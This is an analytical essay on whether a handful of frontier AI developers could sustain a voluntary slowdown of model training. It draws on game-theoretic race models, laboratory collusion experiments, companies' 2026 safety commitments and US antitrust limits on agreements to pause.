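Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. They show restraint if they delay, slow or limit training or release when they could go faster. How many need to hold back depends partly on how long the restraint lasts, because a rival matters only if it can catch up before the delay ends.

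In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which some reports still call xAI, also train large ones. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists these five and the chipmaker Nvidia at a White House meeting in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary safety accord there.

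Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are further back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of a few weeks therefore mainly involves the three leaders, a delay of several months involves about five American companies, and a delay of a year or more also involves the Chinese developers.

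### What developers have said and done

Each of the three leaders has a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. The versions published in 2025 all took account of rivals, so one reckless company could give the others grounds to relax their commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind warned that adoption of its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on what others did.

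Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (reported in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed itself to the first. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman's promise did not commit OpenAI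 to a slower schedule. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the White House accord later that month as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covered internal controls, audits and board oversight.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

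Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay sets those capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group also estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

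Anthropic's delay is not clear evidence of tacit restraint. Amodei attributed it to the company's own safety standards rather than to an expectation that rivals would slow down too. Nobody knows how fast each developer would go if it ignored its rivals' future responses, so the delay can't be compared with a Nash benchmark, as behavior in a laboratory market can.

### What kind of market does the race resemble?

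A race in which the leading AI developer takes almost everything resembles a Bertrand market with identical goods, where the seller with the lowest price gets all the buyers. In such a race, a developer that holds back while the others don't gets almost nothing. The present market is less extreme, since several companies sell competing models and those slightly behind still have customers. But if AI takes over AI research, a short lead could grow into a decisive one, and the market would more closely resemble such a race.

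Slowing by degrees is more like setting quantities. A developer that waits 14 days, trains a smaller model or moves researchers to safety work loses only part of its business if a rival doesn't follow, like a quantity setter whose partner cheats. But partial restraint is harder to recognise. Participants in repeated dilemmas cooperated far less when they could choose any level of cooperation than when they had only two choices. A fixed waiting period might therefore work better than a general promise to take care.

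Both comparisons leave out the danger that restraint is meant to reduce. A seller who cheats on a collusive price gains, at least in that round, but a developer that races may also raise the risk of a catastrophe that would harm the developer itself. The made-up figures below show how this could change its incentives.

| | All rivals hold back | All rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from holding back | 10 | 1 |
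| Profit from racing | 16 | 6 |
| Risk of catastrophe if it holds back | 1% | 18% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it races | 5% | 20% |

If its rivals hold back, racing earns the developer an extra 6 but adds 4 percentage points of risk, so holding back is better if the developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 150. If its rivals race, holding back gives up 5 and removes only 2 points of risk, so it is better only if the loss exceeds 250. Below 150, the developer always does better by racing, as in a standard dilemma. Above 250, it does better by holding back whatever the others do. Between 150 and 250, it does best by matching its rivals, which makes restraint a coordination problem.

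Developers can still fail to coordinate. With a loss of 200, holding back is worth 2 more than racing if all the rivals hold back, and 1 less if they all race. If a single racing rival is enough to make holding back worth 1 less, a developer needs at least a one-in-three chance that every rival will hold back to justify doing the same. If rivals decide independently, it must be 58 per cent confident that each rival will hold back when there are two, 69 per cent when there are three and 80 per cent when there are five. The number of developers therefore matters even when all of them would prefer a slower race.

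Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason to race. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley imagines a developer that expects an 80 per cent chance of success if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of failure, from 20 to 40 per cent. Several developers may each believe that they are the most careful, though at most one can be right. Restraint becomes a coordination problem only if developers fear the race itself more than a rival's victory.

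Safety also differs from collusion in who benefits. Colluding sellers share the whole gain from a high price, at buyers' expense, while much of the gain from safer AI would go to people outside the companies. Developers acting in their own interest would therefore hold back less than the public might want. But employees, customers and governments have reasons to support restraint, whereas buyers and competition authorities try to break up collusion.

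Governments can change the payoffs directly. Amodei proposes giving them the power to block unacceptably risky training or releases. He also suggests a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. An enforced rule would reduce both the gain from racing and the loss from holding back, so each developer would have less need to trust its rivals.

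### Does the number of teams make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of this question. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The "enmity" e measures how much teams mind losing to one another.

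Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.2 above the second team's. If enmity is 1, the second team gets nothing by losing and will give up almost all its safety to win. So the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still be sure of winning. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses safety s, the second team gets 0.5s by losing. It could overtake with a safety level just under s − 0.2, which is worthwhile only if s is above 0.4. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

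More teams raise the average risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead over the second team is 1/(n + 1) with n teams.

| Teams | Risk if capabilities are public, enmity 1 | Same, enmity 0.5 | Same, enmity 1, but capability varies four times as much | Risk if no team knows any capability, enmity 1 |
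|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 32% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% | 39% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% | 80% |
| 6 | 86% | 72% | 50% | 83% |

*Average risk of disaster, calculated from the model's assumptions. Capabilities range from 0 to 1, except in the fourth column, where they range from 0 to 4.*

In this model, the risk rises smoothly with the number of teams, with no jump at three or four. Halving the enmity between four teams lowers the risk more than removing two of them does. Making the teams' capabilities public raises the risk, and when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, it raises it exactly as much as adding one more team does.

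The model describes a single race, so teams can't reward restraint or punish cheating later. The risk rises with the number of teams because each does what is best for itself in a more competitive setting, just as Nash output rises with more Cournot firms. This is not a number effect in the sense used for laboratory markets, and the model doesn't address whether developers would hold back more than self-interest in a single race predicts, as some pairs of sellers do. Counting developers can also exaggerate the danger, because a team far behind the best two makes no difference when capabilities are public.

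Later models qualify the result in other ways. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled developers that gradually adopt whichever strategy does better. The outcome depended crucially on how long the race lasted, and the main results held for both two developers and several. When a developer could win quickly, those that ignored safety tended to prevail. In a longer race, discouraging risks could sometimes leave society worse off by slowing useful progress. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2022) found that cooperation on safety is more likely in small groups, when cooperating requires little sacrifice and when people think the risk of failure is high. These findings support starting with a few developers and a modest commitment.

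### Numbers and unequal positions

The experiments give some reason for hope if only the three leading developers need to hold back. Groups of three sellers colluded substantially in Karlsruhe, though hardly at all in most older experiments. If five or six developers must hold back, the evidence from markets where sellers could not communicate is much less favourable.

Inequality makes restraint harder. In the experiments, giving one of several equal sellers a stronger product reduced collusion about as much as adding a third seller did. Developers differ in computing power, money and how advanced their models are, so any way of slowing down would affect them unequally. Equal delays would preserve the leader's advantage, a common limit on capability would let the others catch up, and a limit on computing power would most restrict whichever company has the most. Sellers who couldn't talk struggled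 to find an unequal division that suited everyone, and developers may have the same difficulty.

In the race model, inequality between developers seems to favour restraint, because a developer with a long lead can slow down alone without being overtaken. The experiments concern restraint that depends on cooperation, which developers in a close race need if they are to slow down. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so they mostly need this second kind of restraint.

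### What rivals can see

Developers can see each other's releases, but not most of each other's training or internal use of AI. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know whether Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might have finished one round of training and be using its computers for the next stage. If restraint looks the same as a normal gap between models, rivals can't reward it.

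Embedded evaluators could help by confirming what a company is doing, but the experiments suggest that their effect also depends on what else they reveal. When sellers could see which rival earned the most, some copied its aggressive output. Yet in one experiment with groups of three, stable collusion occurred only when sellers could see each rival's output. The race model also suggests that knowing rivals' capabilities can make teams less careful. Evaluators may therefore do the most good if they report whether each company kept its promises without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

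Amodei hopes visible success will make other companies copy good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. This is like copying the exemplary firm rather than the top earner, and it works best if careful companies also attract the best staff and customers. But if a safety-minded company has to lead the field to have this influence, its rivals may copy its speed too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as well as towards higher standards.

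### Punishment and the end of the race

Speeding up is a poor way to punish a developer that breaks a slowdown, because it takes business from careful companies as well as the offender. If the race is dangerous, it also endangers the company doing the punishing. Targeted responses would be better, and in Cournot experiments the option of punishing a particular rival increased collusion most in larger groups. Employees could leave the offender, customers could switch to a competitor, and governments could restrict its models. Companies have fewer options, because a joint refusal to deal with a rival would raise further antitrust questions.

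Restraint is also harder to sustain if the race has a decisive end. Suppose each new generation of models has a one-in-four chance of settling the race. The discount factor then can't be above 0.75. Under the standard theory, the minimum discount factor needed for collusion among firms that set prices for identical goods rises from 0.67 with three firms to 0.83 with six. Three firms could therefore sustain collusion and four would be at the limit, but five or six could not. Developers may also have little time to learn restraint, since trios in the longest quantity-setting experiment needed hundreds of rounds to reduce their output.

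The temptation to cheat would probably grow as superintelligence came closer. Afterimage, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, expected Amodei not to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only a few months away, because cheating earlier would sacrifice trust for a small gain. Present restraint is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do when it mattered most. Participants in laboratory markets with a known end date often colluded until the last few rounds, but they were not competing for a prize that might decide the future of their industry.

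### What may competitors discuss?

Letting firms talk to each other is the most effective remedy found in the experiments, but AI developers can't simply adopt it, because American law treats an agreement to slow down very differently from separate decisions to do so.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits and harms to competition. But they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without considering any justification, and Felstead warns that they could treat a joint pause this way. A good motive might not help, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

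Felstead shows that the legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. Each developer can lawfully decide for itself to pause when a model fails a safety test, even under public pressure. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor that can trigger pauses are easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky. A formal agreement to pause together carries the greatest risk. Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that the developers made an agreement.

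Some safety cooperation doesn't restrict output. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several existing legal routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Discussing how to test a model carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release one.

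AI developers have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, says the 2000 guidelines on such collaboration are no longer in force. The FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the acting head of the department's antitrust division said in April he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

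Officials became more openly sceptical after Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. In September, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The European Union abolished individual antitrust exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes.

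Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested that companies could ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation, which would also solve much of the legal problem, since companies that obey a legal duty to stop aren't conspiring.

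Public statements carry some legal risk too. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs will have to show that those statements reflect an agreement rather than separate decisions.

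The law therefore gives developers the most freedom to use the kind of communication that worked least well in the laboratory. Developers can announce their own plans, but price announcements hardly helped groups of three or four sellers collude. Free discussion brought similar groups close to the collusive price, but developers can't negotiate a common slowdown without legal risk. Developers' announcements may work somewhat better than those in the experiments, because a company can back its words with a costly delay or let evaluators check them.

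### Could three to six developers hold back unaided?

The best argument for expecting restraint is that only three leading companies may need to act for a short delay to work, and two of them have publicly endorsed pacing. All three would gain from avoiding a catastrophe, so they may have more reason to cooperate than sellers in a price war. In repeated dilemma experiments, groups of four cooperated far more when cooperating cost little. A first step that requires little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators, could likewise be easy to match and make larger steps less risky. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators fits this pattern.

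The case against expecting restraint to work is that small sacrifices by developers may not slow dangerous progress much, while large ones recreate the conditions in which larger groups usually fail to collude. A long slowdown needs more participants, including some in China, and gives each of them more to gain by cheating. Those participants are unequal, can't easily observe each other's training and can't safely negotiate. In 2023, an open letter asked all developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and Felstead notes that none did. Anthropic still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

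The leaders could therefore plausibly hold back for a short time when it costs them little, but the experiments give little reason to expect five or six developers to sustain a long and costly slowdown without outside help. A clearer test would be whether, after Anthropic's delay, a rival also waits when it is ready to train or release a stronger model and its own safety rules would let it proceed. If several rivals waited, and continued to do so as their models improved, they would show more restraint than most laboratory groups of that size that could not communicate.
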